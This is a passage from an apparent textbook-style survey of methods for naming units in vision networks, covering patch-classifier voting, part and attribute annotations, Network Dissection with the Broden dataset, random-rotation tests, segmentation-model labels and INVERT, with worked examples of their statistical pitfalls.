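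The top patches of real units are less consistent. If each patch has only a 75% chance of showing a nose, and the classifier never calls anything else a nose, the chance of an outright majority falls to 58%. *Nose* may still be the most common label, but its share of the votes should be reported with the name, because 14 votes out of 15 are much better evidence for a nose detector than six.

The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added, provided each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that independence usually fails because even voters who never speak to each other may rely on the same misleading evidence, and then they tend to be wrong together. In the patch vote, one classifier casts all 15 votes, so any flaw in its training can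 affect all of them.

Suppose the classifier systematically mistakes eyes for noses, labelling 30% of eye patches *eyes* and 70% *nose*. For a unit whose 15 top patches all show eyes, the same formula gives a 95% chance that most of the labels will be *nose*. Collecting more patches would make the wrong name even more likely. The overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because if the classifier is right for 78% of the patches with each of the other five labels, its average over six equally common labels is still 70%. The majority vote would still name units for those five labels correctly about 99% of the time.

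Separately trained models can also make the same errors, which a majority vote won't correct if most of the models share them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested language models on multiple-choice questions about law. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, while the best single model reached 90.5%. Legal questions differ greatly from image patches, but several patch classifiers trained on the same 480 crops could easily share errors too.

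### Correcting for the classifier's errors

If the researcher knows which errors the classifier tends to make, there is a better method than counting votes. Take the classifier that confuses eyes with noses, and suppose that it labels nose patches as *nose* 78% of the time and as *eyes* 10% of the time. A unit's 15 patches come out as ten *nose* and five *eyes*. *Nose* wins the vote. But five *eyes* labels would be unusual for a nose unit and quite normal for an eye unit. The ratio of the two probabilities is

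(0.3⁵ · 0.7¹⁰) / (0.1⁵ · 0.78¹⁰) ≈ 82.

If eye units and nose units were equally common, the unit would be 82 times more likely to be an eye unit than a nose unit. The calculation again treats the patches as independent, and it requires error rates measured on patches that the network selected. It could not distinguish the two kinds of unit if the classifier assigned each label equally often to eye patches and nose patches.

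Oikarinen and colleagues used a simpler form of this calculation for human raters. They asked paid workers to mark the images that showed a concept, and the workers were wrong about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". Suppose that a concept appears in 1% of images and that two workers independently mark the same image. The probability that it shows the concept is

(0.01 · 0.87²) / (0.01 · 0.87² + 0.99 · 0.13²) ≈ 31%.

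Counting votes would accept the image, although both workers are probably wrong. Replacing the fixed 1% with an image-text model's estimate for each image gave similar accuracy at about a fifth of the cost of the other ways of combining ratings. The rule assumes that every rater errs at random and at the same rate, so it would not correct a consistent confusion between eyes and noses.

Rare concepts cause a similar problem when a researcher uses the patch classifier to find every nose in a large collection, for instance to measure how many noses a unit misses. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patches show a nose and that the classifier is 87% accurate both on patches with noses and on patches without them. It would find 87 of the noses but also label 1,287 other patches as noses, so only about 6% of the patches labelled *nose* would show one. A unit that responded to every nose and nothing else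 would then seem to miss most noses.

### One classifier for each kind of object

APPLE needs a separate patch classifier for each category. The three classifiers in the experiment took about 1,440 hand-cropped patches. At that rate, ImageNet's 1,000 categories would take about 480,000. Later methods avoid much of this work by using segmentation models or image-text models, which already cover many kinds of object.

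Separate classifiers also make names harder to compare. If a unit responds to the eyes of both bears and dogs, one classifier labels it on bear photographs and another on dog photographs, and the two may disagree. APPLE also applies the wrong vocabulary to photographs that the network misclassifies, which are among those a researcher would most want to explain. If the network mistakes a person in a white coat for a polar bear, APPLE can label the person's hand as *paws*, another bear part or *none*, but never as *hand*.

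Konam and colleagues suggest listing each object's parts by web search and paying online workers to crop the examples. They also propose a universal collection of patches, a better classifier and more training data. These changes would make the method easier to extend, and a universal collection could give every object the same labels. For the importance measures, they suggest covering the selected patches and checking whether the category's score changes. This would test whether the network relies on those parts of the photograph, which the location results cannot do.

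The last proposal is to let the classifier use the surroundings of a patch. A dark spot between two ears is probably an eye or a nose, and its position on the face would usually show which. But a unit in layer 7 depends on a region only 40 pixels wide. If that region looks the same for an eye and a nose, the unit cannot distinguish them. Context would then make the patch labels more accurate, but "dark round spot" would still be the better name for the unit.

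## Comparing units with annotated body parts and attributes

A patch classifier's errors carry over into the names it gives units. Researchers can avoid this by using photographs in which people have outlined the parts. If a unit's strongest responses consistently fall on outlined wheels and rarely elsewhere, the researcher can call it a wheel unit without using a second model. The outlines also help distinguish units for parts that always appear together, such as beaks and eyes, because they show which part a response falls on.

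In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) examined in this way a version of AlexNet that other researchers had trained to detect objects. They used photographs from PASCAL-Part, which has pixel-by-pixel outlines of object parts. They put a box around each outline, merged labels such as "front left wheel" and "back left wheel", and dropped parts that were tiny or had too few examples, which left 105 parts of 16 kinds of object. Newer collections are larger. The one in *PARTONOMY* (2025) has more than four times as many part labels as PACO, another widely used dataset. Broden, the dataset used in *Network Dissection*, also covers materials and colours.

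### From activation peaks to part detections

To test one unit on one part, such as a horse's leg, the researchers went through these steps:

1. Crop the photograph to the horse, with a little background, and stretch it to the network's input size.

2. Find every local peak in the unit's activation map. Each peak counts as a detection, however weak, and its activation is its score.

3. Turn each peak into a box, starting from its receptive field and adjusting the position and shape with a regression.

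4. Remove near-duplicate boxes, keeping the strongest.

5. Compare the boxes with the annotated ones. A detection is correct if its IoU with a horse's leg is at least 0.4. IoU, or intersection over union, is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

The third step needs a regression because a receptive field rarely fits a part. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, the receptive field is 163 pixels wide. If a square part lies entirely inside it, the IoU is the ratio of the two areas. The part must therefore be at least 163 · √0.4 ≈ 103 pixels wide to reach an IoU of 0.4, which is about 45% of the width of the 227-pixel input image.

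Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each pair of unit and part. Its input γ consists of the position of the peak and the nine activations in the 3 by 3 block around it. Four numbers describe the correct box: a horizontal shift, a vertical shift, a width and a height. For each of these numbers t, the regression finds the weights w that minimise

Σₖ aₖ (tₖ − w · γₖ)²,

where k runs over activations centred inside an annotated box of the part, and aₖ is the strength of activation k. Strong activations therefore have more influence on the fit.

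The final score is average precision. The researcher goes through the detections from strongest to weakest and, at each correct one, records the share of detections so far that were correct. Average precision is the mean of these shares, with a zero included for every leg the unit missed. If there are four legs and a unit's three detections are right, wrong and right, its average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 0 + 0)/4 ≈ 42%. A high score requires both a high hit rate, counted here over individual legs, and a low false share.

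### What the regression adds

For each part, the researchers picked the unit with the highest average precision. In layer 5, the mean over all 105 parts was 6.1% without the regression and 19.0% with it. Without the regression, units could detect only large parts, such as a cow's torso.

However, the regression may credit a unit with information that comes from elsewhere. A unit in the first layer depends on a region only 11 pixels wide, which is too small to show a horse's torso. Without the regression, these units scored zero on horse torsos, but with it the best one reached 48.7%. This is probably because every crop shows a whole horse at the same size, so the torso is always in roughly the same place and the regression can learn a typical box. The improvement from layer 1 to layer 5 is therefore more informative than the layer 5 score alone. The table gives average precision in per cent,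 and its last two columns are for sets of units used together.

| Part | Best unit, layer 1 | Best unit, layer 5 | Best set found, layer 5 | Units in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle's body | 73.0 | 81.0 | 87.3 | 25 |
| Horse's torso | 48.7 | 65.2 | 72.3 | 29 |
| Person's head | 6.6 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 1 |
| Cat's head | 16.8 | 53.9 | 59.1 | 10 |
| Cow's head | 12.9 | 24.6 | 41.7 | 34 |
| Horse's leg | 6.3 | 23.4 | 33.0 | 14 |
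| Horse's ear | 0.9 | 6.1 | 6.6 | 4 |
| Person's foot | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6 |

The unit for people's heads has the strongest evidence of any single part unit. It scored 58.2%, while no unit in the first layer scored above 6.6%. Its name is still less certain than the score suggests, because the regression could enlarge a box around an eye until it fits the head, and a unit that detects eyes would then score as a unit for heads.

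### Combining units

One unit might respond to wheels seen from the side and another to wheels seen at an angle, so the researchers looked for the set of units whose pooled detections had the highest average precision. A layer of 256 units has 2²⁵⁶ possible sets, far too many to try, so they used a genetic algorithm, which represents each set as a string of 256 zeros and ones. It starts with 200 random strings that contain about five units each. In each of 100 rounds, it is more likely to select strings with higher average precision, then splices pairs of them together and flips some digits at random.

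Choosing sets of units with a genetic algorithm raised the mean for layer 5 from 19.0% to 24.2%. Choosing the same number of units by individual score gave only 18.8%, because the best units often respond to the same view of a part and each adds false detections. Using all 256 units gave 9.2%. Of the units the algorithm chose, 57% were not among the best individual ones.

Pooling detections ignores which units are inactive at the same spot. In *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used this information too. They recorded the activations of all 512 units at each position in one layer of VGG-16 as a list. They sorted the lists into about 200 clusters for each kind of vehicle, and a cluster fired wherever the list was close enough to its centre. The best single units had a mean average precision of 36% for parts of cars and 23% for parts of trains, while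 the best clusters had 53% and 39%. We cannot compare these scores with the AlexNet scores, because a detection only had to fall within 56 pixels of the part's centre. Many clusters responded to several similar parts, such as the front and side windows of a car, so some of the annotators' distinctions were finer than the network's.

### How many parts have a detector

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as having a detector if the best set of units in layer 5 had an average precision above 30%, and 34 of the 105 parts met this criterion. When they instead required a hit rate above 50% and ignored false detections, 71 parts qualified. For many parts, then, a set of units responds to most examples but also fires often on other things.

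The numbers, even the figure of 34, would probably be lower on new, uncropped photographs. The test used only crops of the right object, so a unit for horse legs kept its score even if it also fired on table legs. The photographs came from the network's own training set, and the genetic algorithm maximised the same score that the researchers report.

The network's task also matters. An AlexNet trained to recognise scenes reached 18.1% in layer 5 with sets of units, about 6 points less than the one trained to detect objects. VGG-16, trained to detect objects, reached 26.1% in its last convolutional layer but only 12.9% in its seventh, not far above the 9.6% for AlexNet's first layer. APPLE takes its units from layers 5 to 7 of VGG-16, so the low score supports the suspicion that a vocabulary of body parts suits those layers poorly.

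### Why large parts score best

Average precision correlated at 0.7 with the size of the part relative to its object. The regression probably explains some of this, since a typical box is more likely to overlap a torso than an ear.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also give a second reason, which is that the network learns the parts that help it recognise objects. To measure how discriminative a part is, they blacked it out and recorded how far the score for the correct object fell. This fall had a correlation of 0.65 with average precision. But blacking out a large part removes more of the picture, and the fall had a correlation of 0.87 with size. The standard formula for holding size constant gives

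(0.65 − 0.70 · 0.87) / √((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.87²)) ≈ 0.12.

Units generally detect larger parts better, but there are exceptions. Bicycle wheels, motorbike wheels and people's heads each fill only about 20% of the object's area, yet the average precision for detecting them was around 60%. The network's reliance on these parts to recognise the object may explain the exceptions. For bicycles, the wheel was the only part whose removal greatly affected the network's score.

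### What people saw in the same units

PASCAL-Part leaves out many parts, such as the door handles of cars, so it cannot show how many units respond to parts. The researchers therefore asked two expert annotators to name units as well. For each of the 256 units in layer 5 and each of the 16 kinds of object, an annotator looked at the ten photographs of that object that activated the unit most, with the active regions highlighted. If the highlighted regions showed the same concept in at least seven photographs, the annotator named it. On questions that both annotators answered, they chose the same type of answer 79% of the time.

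On average, for each kind of object, 7% of the units (about 18) responded to a part. Another 3% responded to backgrounds such as grass, and 10% to something else, such as a colour, a piece of a part or several parts together. The annotators found no common concept for 78% of the units.

The earlier study by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues found a consistent theme in far more units, about 60%, but its workers saw each unit's strongest images from the whole collection. Here, an annotator judging a wheel unit on cats saw the ten photographs of cats that activated it most, although the unit may hardly respond to cats. The 7% therefore understates how many units respond to a part of some object. Looking at one kind of object at a time did reveal units with several meanings. One unit responded to wheels in photographs of cars, legs in photographs of cows and paws in photographs of cats, so a researcher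 who had looked only at cars would have named it "wheel".

The annotators found units for 59 of the parts in PASCAL-Part, compared with 34 parts when units were matched by average precision. The annotators' test was easier because it covered only the top ten images for each unit and kind of object. They also named 29 parts that the dataset lacks, including bicycle spokes, and preferred "belly" or "back" where the dataset has only "torso".

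To find out which units the network depended on, the researchers set each one to zero and measured how much the score for the correct object fell. For each kind of object, only about nine of the 256 units had a clear effect. The average score was 69.2, and it fell by 48.6 when these nine were removed and by 28.8 when all the others were removed. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) similarly found in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that removing a single unit has little effect on overall accuracy but can greatly reduce accuracy on particular categories.

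Of the roughly nine influential units, 40% responded to a part, compared with 7% of all units. Someone who examined only these nine would find about four part units, while nine random units would usually include one or none. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier researchers, including Zeiler and Fergus, overestimated how common part units are. Looking at a few strong responses would have led to the same overestimate. However, only about four of the 18 part units were influential, so most units with a part name make little difference on their own.

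### Attributes without a location

An attribute is a property, such as "furry" or "striped", that many different things can share. Unlike a paw, which a person can outline, "furry" applies to nearly the whole bear, so datasets usually record it as present or absent for the image, or even for the species. A researcher can compare a unit's values on images with and without the attribute, but cannot check whether the unit responds in the right place. Some attributes involve a location. *Recognizing Part Attributes with Insufficient Data* (2019) treats "the wing is black" as two tasks, finding the wing and recognising the pattern there.

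Ozeki and Okatani, in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks in Terms of Category-level Attributes*, searched for the best single unit for each of 85 attributes of 50 animals. They used a late layer with 4,096 units, each giving one value for the whole image. For each unit, they made one histogram of its values on images with the attribute and another on images without it, scaled both to an area of 1, and measured the overlap s. If the two groups are equally large, the highest possible accuracy in telling them apart from the unit's value alone is 1 − s/2. This is 82% for "stripes", 75% for "furry" and 62% for "smelly". A photograph cannot show a smell, so the 62% indicates how well the best of 4,096 units can do by picking up other differences between the animals. The result for "furry" is better, but not by a wide margin.

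Labels that apply to a whole species can also lead to wrong names. The best unit for "hands" separated its images better than the one for "stripes", but in this dataset only primates have the label "hands", and the unit seems to respond to primates. The name "stripes" is more convincing, because that unit's top images included zebras, tigers, raccoons and skunks, which have little else in common visually. The best unit for "black" did even worse than the one for "smelly". One likely reason is that every sheep has the label "black" because some sheep are black.

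### Attribute-centric nodes

Escorcia, Niebles and Ghanem (2015), in *On the Relationship between Visual Attributes and Convolutional Networks*, looked for groups of activations instead of single units. They ran 9,600 images with labels for 25 attributes through AlexNet and recorded all of its roughly 660,000 activations, counting every position in every activation map separately. For each attribute, they found the weights w that minimise

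Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − lᵢ)², subject to Σₘ |wₘ| ≤ µ,

where xᵢ is the list of activations for image i, and lᵢ is 1 if the image has the attribute and 0 if not. The limit µ forces most of the weights to zero. The activations that keep a weight are the attribute-centric nodes.

With µ at 200, about 1.2% of the activations had a nonzero weight, or 8,000 per attribute, and they separated the images used for fitting almost perfectly. This is weak evidence by itself, because with far more activations than images, a weighted sum can fit nearly any set of labels. New images are a better test, and on those the AUC (the chance that a random image with the attribute scores higher than one without it) averaged 89.0%. The network clearly contains information about attributes, but it could be spread over thousands of weak clues. With about 3,000 activations, the AUC was 51% even on the images used for fitting, barely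 better than guessing.

After adjusting for the size of each layer, Escorcia and colleagues found that more than 60% of the nodes that attributes relied on were in the last three layers. Colours such as blue also relied on early layers, while "furry", "metallic" and "wooden" relied mostly on late ones. "Furry" shared many nodes with "black" and "brown", which often describe the same images. The weights alone cannot show whether those nodes respond to fur or to the usual colours of furry animals.

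The researchers then set the nodes for all 25 attributes to zero. The network's accuracy fell further than when they removed an equal number of random activations from each layer, in some settings by more than 20 percentage points. The comparison is probably too easy, because many random activations are zero most of the time and removing them changes nothing.

Removing the nodes for "black", "brown" and "furry" lowered average precision by 50 points for the indri, a kind of lemur, and by 38 for the Chesapeake Bay retriever. It rose slightly for bathtubs and chains. The network therefore relies on these nodes to recognise such animals, but the result would be much the same if the nodes responded to dark mammals in general, furry or not.

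### Attributes of birds

Much of the recent work uses CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, one online worker judged 312 attributes, such as the colour of the wings. Many researchers replace these judgements with the majority answer for the species. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the two kinds of label agree in only about 82% of cases, partly because a photograph may not show the bird's legs or tail. When they trained models on the species labels to predict attributes from small patches, the models often predicted attributes of the body, wings and tail from the head, which helps to identify the species and therefore the label.

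In a vision transformer, even a response at the correct body part can contain information from elsewhere in the image. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tried to predict attributes of a bird's head from the network's features at the wing, and vice versa. These predictions were almost as accurate as those made from the correct part. Separating the parts before the network processed them substantially reduced the problem.

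One way to avoid these problems is to change a single attribute and check whether the unit's activation changes. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) first matched sparse-autoencoder features to the CUB attributes, using each photograph's attribute labels. They chose up to three features per attribute and counted the set as firing if any of them fired. As with parts in AlexNet, sets matched better than single features. This rule suits an attribute that can look several different ways, but it cannot express one that requires two features at once. For example, a "stripes" feature and a "belly" feature could not capture "striped belly", because the set would also fire on every plain belly.

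One test used an image generator to edit photographs so that, for example, a solid breast became spotted while the bird, its pose and the background stayed the same. A set of features that responds to spotted breasts should start firing after this edit. For one common type of sparse autoencoder, increasing the number of features improved the match with the labels but sharply weakened the response to the edits. The extra features apparently tracked things that tend to occur with an attribute rather than the attribute itself. A similar test for "furry" would need pairs of pictures of the same animal in the same colour, one with fur and one without.

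## Comparing units with pixel-by-pixel concept labels

PASCAL-Part covers the parts of only 16 kinds of object, so it has no label for a unit that responds to brick walls or the colour red. *Network Dissection* compares every unit with a much wider range of concepts. Bau and colleagues enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image and check whether the strongest activations cover the pixels labelled with a concept, without using a regression to adjust the boxes.

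### The Broden dataset

The concepts come from Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled dataset", which Bau and colleagues made by merging five collections of annotated images.

| Kind of concept | Labels | Average number of images per label |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

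These labels add up to 1,376. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, gives a total of 1,197, probably because some words appear under more than one kind.

Most annotations outline part of an image, while scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A program assigned one of 11 colour names to every pixel. The researchers merged synonyms, dropped distinctions such as "left" and "top", and kept only labels with at least ten images. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on the left front leg of a cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

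### From activation map to label

The method needs only a forward run of the network on the Broden images. For each unit, it then goes through these steps:

1. Set a threshold. The researcher collects the unit's activations a at every position in every image and finds the value T that only the top 0.5% exceed, so that P(a > T) = 0.005. In AlexNet's fifth layer, where a map has 169 values, this is less than one value per image on average.

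2. Enlarge the map. Bilinear interpolation fills in the pixels between the map's values with weighted averages of the nearest ones. Each original value sits at the centre of its receptive field.

3. Mark the region M(x) of image x where the enlarged map reaches T.

4. Compare this region with the annotated region L(x, c) for every concept c, using a single IoU for the whole dataset:

IoU(c) = Σₓ |M(x) ∩ L(x, c)| / Σₓ |M(x) ∪ L(x, c)|,

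where the bars stand for the number of pixels.

5. Take the concept with the highest IoU as the label. The unit counts as a detector of that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

Step 4 sums over the images before dividing, so a unit's score falls if it fires in an image that lacks the concept. Suppose a unit's region and the lamps in one photograph share 300 pixels and together cover 1,000, which gives an IoU of 0.30 for "lamp". If the unit also fires on 500 pixels in a second photograph, which has no lamp, the IoU over both falls to 300/1,500 = 0.20. The sums leave out images that have no labels of the concept's kind, since a photograph without any object labels can't show whether a lamp unit is right.

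Bau and colleagues score a whole layer by counting the different concepts that have a detector in it. They call this the number of unique detectors.

### How the threshold and the cut-off interact

How strict a cut-off of 0.04 is depends on how common the concept is. Suppose a unit fires on 0.5% of all pixels, all of them inside a concept that covers 5% of the pixels. The two regions share 0.5% of the pixels and together cover 5%, so the IoU is 0.10. If the concept instead covers 20% of the pixels, the IoU is only 0.5/20 = 0.025, and the unit gets no label even though it fires only inside the concept.

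A unit that fires on a share τ of the pixels can score at most τ/c for a concept that covers a larger share c. With τ at 0.5%, a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels can never become a label. A concept that covers less than 0.02% can't either, because the unit's region is more than 25 times as large as the concept's.

Between these limits, the cut-off is lenient for rare concepts and strict for common ones. For a concept that covers 0.5% of the pixels, a unit passes if about 8% of its region lies inside the concept. The required share rises to about 42% for a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, and to 100% for one that covers 12.5%. Every pixel has one of 11 colours, so each colour covers 9% of the pixels on average. To be named for an average colour, a unit needs about 74% of its region to have that colour, a much larger share than it would need for a rare object.

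Zhou and colleagues tried other thresholds, from 0.25% to 4%, on the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. With looser thresholds, more units received general labels such as colours and textures. For example, the labels of a painting unit and a horse unit both changed to "brown". This is partly a result of the formula. At a threshold of 4%, a unit whose active pixels all fall within a concept covering 20% of the pixels scores 0.20, which can be high enough for a common concept to become the unit's label. But the units do also respond to brown in general, and Zhou and colleagues chose the tight threshold to bring out the more specific response.

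However, the label describes only the top 0.5% of the unit's activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) found that networks also use lower activations in their decisions. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports a similar finding. La Rosa and colleagues therefore divide a unit's activations into several ranges and label each range separately. The horse unit could then be labelled "horse" for its strongest activations and "brown" for lower ones.

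### Comparing networks by their labels

Changing the cut-off changes how many units count as detectors, but Bau and colleagues found that the ranking of networks stayed the same, so comparisons between networks are more reliable than the counts themselves. Among networks trained on scenes or objects, ResNet had the most unique detectors and AlexNet the fewest. Part of this difference may come from size, since a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. Tripling AlexNet's fifth layer to 768 units raised the number of unique detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added little.

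A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, as expected, since its input contains no colour. This comparison also serves as a check on the method.

Labels can also be used to track how a unit changes with further training. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on objects and retrained it on scenes. Of the 256 units in the fifth layer, 139 kept their label and 117 changed, including one that went from white dogs to waterfalls. Most of the changes were less drastic than the labels suggest, because the old and new concepts looked alike: 47 pairs had a similar shape, 31 a similar texture and 18 a similar colour. A unit may respond to white, streaky areas both before and after retraining, even though the best available label for them changes.

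### What people thought of the labels

To check the labels, the researchers showed Amazon Mechanical Turk workers 15 images for each unit of a scene-trained AlexNet, with the most active patches highlighted. The workers voted on whether a word or phrase described most of the patches. Some descriptions came from *Network Dissection* and others from people who had described the same units in the earlier study by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues. The workers saw the descriptions in random order and did not know the source of each one.

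| Layer | Units people could interpret | Human labels accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

In the first layer, the automatic labels were wrong more often than right. Bau and colleagues put this down to Broden's vocabulary, whose colours and textures fitted only a minority of the units. In a later layer, people described one unit as "horizontal lines", while the method labelled it "crosswalk". By the fifth layer, the automatic labels did much better, especially for whole objects, with 75% accepted. For textures, workers accepted only 39%, compared with 96% of the human labels.

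The percentages cover only units that people could interpret, which leaves out 62 of the 256 units in the fifth layer. If the method's labels for all 62 were wrong, the share of good labels in that layer would fall from 71% to 54%. The selection also favours the human labels, because a unit entered the test only if workers had already accepted its human description once. The 20-percentage-point gap in the fifth layer is therefore probably somewhat too large.

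The workers also judged only the top patches, so their votes are a rough test of top-patch precision and not of the hit rate.

### Mixing the units at random

There are more than a thousand concepts, so almost any pattern of activity might match one by chance. We would then learn little about the units from their names. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 units in the fifth layer of a scene-trained AlexNet with 256 random mixtures of them.

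At each position in the image, the layer produces a list f(x) of 256 numbers. The researchers multiplied this list by a random rotation matrix Q. Each number in the new list Qf(x) is a weighted sum of all 256 units, with some weights positive and others negative. A mixture of a lamp unit, a grass unit and 254 others will usually respond to a bit of everything. No information is lost, because the transposed matrix Qᵀ reverses the rotation. If g is the rest of the network, then

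g(f(x)) = g(Qᵀ(Qf(x))),

so a network that starts by undoing the rotation gives exactly the same answers as before.

The full rotation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%. That number should have stayed about the same if concepts were as easy to find in mixtures as in single units. Smaller rotations, which keep each new unit closer to one of the old ones, reduced it less. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and found a large drop in both.

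They also retrained the layers above the fifth, with and without the rotation. Scene recognition accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. The rotated layer was about as useful to the network as the original, although far fewer of its units had names.

This is good evidence that the names reflect something about single units and not only the size of the vocabulary. A common explanation is that networks replace negative values with zero in each unit separately, which makes single units different from mixtures. However, about a fifth as many detectors remained after the rotation, so an IoU just above 0.04 is weak evidence that a unit has specialised in a concept. The top patches can be even less informative. For heads, the best random mixture had top patches that looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best single unit's.

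The test compares units only with random mixtures, so it doesn't show whether carefully chosen mixtures would be better still. In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) searched, without concept labels, for a rotation after which only a few of the new units fire at any one position. When they then named the new units with Broden, the rotated layer scored better than the original on measures adapted from *Network Dissection*.

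Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, reached a similar conclusion for an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small photographs. They sorted the layer's activations into 256 clusters and used the centre of each as a mixture of units. The five images that most activated a mixture resembled one another more than the top five for a single unit did. This evidence is weaker because a program judged the resemblance, and its ratings matched people's judgments only moderately. Together, the two studies suggest that single units are much better places to look for concepts than random mixtures, though they are not the best places.

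### Replacing human annotation with a segmentation model

Broden limits the method to images that people have already annotated. In the 2020 version, Bau and colleagues instead used a segmentation network, trained on annotated scenes, to label the objects, parts and materials in any image pixel by pixel. A simple rule converted pixel values to colour names. They also widened the cutoff from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 1%, so a concept that covers up to 25% of the pixels can now become a label.

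The new vocabulary has 1,825 concepts, most of them parts. Besides ordinary parts, the researchers added the top, bottom, left and right halves of the box around each object, which makes 1,340 halves for 335 kinds of object.

They applied the method to the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained to recognise scenes. The layer's 512 units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, again with a cut-off of 0.04. Several of these 93 concepts, such as "airplane" and "head", matched more than one unit. Units two convolutional layers earlier matched only 28 kinds of object but slightly more parts, 25.

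The main advantage of using a segmentation model is that it lets researchers use any images they like. Bau and colleagues tested the VGG-16 on held-out photographs from the collection that supplied its training images. They also examined a network that generates pictures of kitchens. Nobody could have annotated those pictures in advance, but the segmentation model could outline the ovens and chairs in them. One middle layer of the generator had 19 units that matched objects and 41 that matched parts, with several units for some concepts, such as ovens and chairs.

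The disadvantage is that the reference labels are now often wrong. The segmentation model's mean IoU was 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. Errors unrelated to the unit mostly lower its score. For example, if a unit covers half of all lamp pixels and nothing else, its IoU is 0.50. If the segmentation model finds only 40% of the lamp pixels, scattered independently of the unit's region, the IoU falls to 20/70 ≈ 0.29. This unit would still be labelled "lamp", but a weaker one could drop below the cut-off.

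Consistent errors are more serious because they produce wrong names. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) used a newer segmentation model that accepts any list of words. The model often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines, so a unit that responded to tanks could end up with the name "arcade machine". More images would not correct this, just as more patches do not help a patch classifier that mistakes eyes for noses. La Rosa and Gilpin note that such errors are easy to spot by looking at the images. In a subtler case, the labels "CD player" and "video player" were probably used for the same kind of object.

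They measured how much the choice of outlines matters by labelling the 512 units of a scene-trained ResNet-18 twice, once with human outlines and once with the model's. Each label could combine up to three concepts. For each unit's highest range of activations, the average IoU was 0.070 with human outlines and 0.079 with the model's. But only 56% of the concepts in the labels were the same, so similar scores don't mean similar labels. The slightly higher score also doesn't show that the model's labels are better, because each set of labels was scored against the outlines that produced it.

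Their results for a network trained on bird species show when a segmentation model is most useful. They had no suitable human outlines for the bird photographs, so they first tried annotated photographs of general scenes, which gave units labels such as "pool table" and "car". A segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary, applied to the bird photographs, gave labels such as "bird" and "animal", which are correct but useless for telling species apart. With a word list that included bird species, colours and parts, the newer model gave more specific labels. Participants in a 100-person study rated the relevance of these labels at 4.3 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for the fixed vocabulary and 1.5 for the labels from general scenes. However, the fixed vocabulary's labels matched the highlighted regions somewhat better, probably because "bird" is rarely wrong for a photograph of a bird.

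### INVERT: one label for the whole image

Outlines are unnecessary if the method asks only whether a concept is present somewhere in the image. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, take this approach. Their method, INVERT, reduces each activation map to its average, so that a unit has one value f(x) per image. It then chooses the concept with the highest AUC, calculated over pairs of images:

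AUC = (number of pairs with f(x) < f(y)) / (n₀ · n₁),

where x runs over the n₀ images without the concept and y over the n₁ images with it. Suppose a unit's values are 5 and 3 on two photographs with a beak and 4 and 1 on two without. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. A unit that ignores beaks would score about 0.5.

INVERT needs no activation threshold and works for units that have no map, such as those in the last layers of many networks. It also takes less computing time, because it compares one number per image instead of thousands of pixels.

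Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on output units, whose correct names are known because each stands for one category. On three networks trained on ImageNet, INVERT named 73% to 87% of the 1,000 output units correctly, compared with 19% to 20% for *Network Dissection*. This comparison is hardly fair to *Network Dissection*, because these units give a single number per image and so have no map to compare with an outline, and the outlines were just boxes around the objects. On two segmentation networks, whose output units do have maps, INVERT did as well or better without using any outlines. It named 98.8% of the units correctly on one network, against 95.1% for *Network Dissection*, and both methods scored 95.2% on the other.

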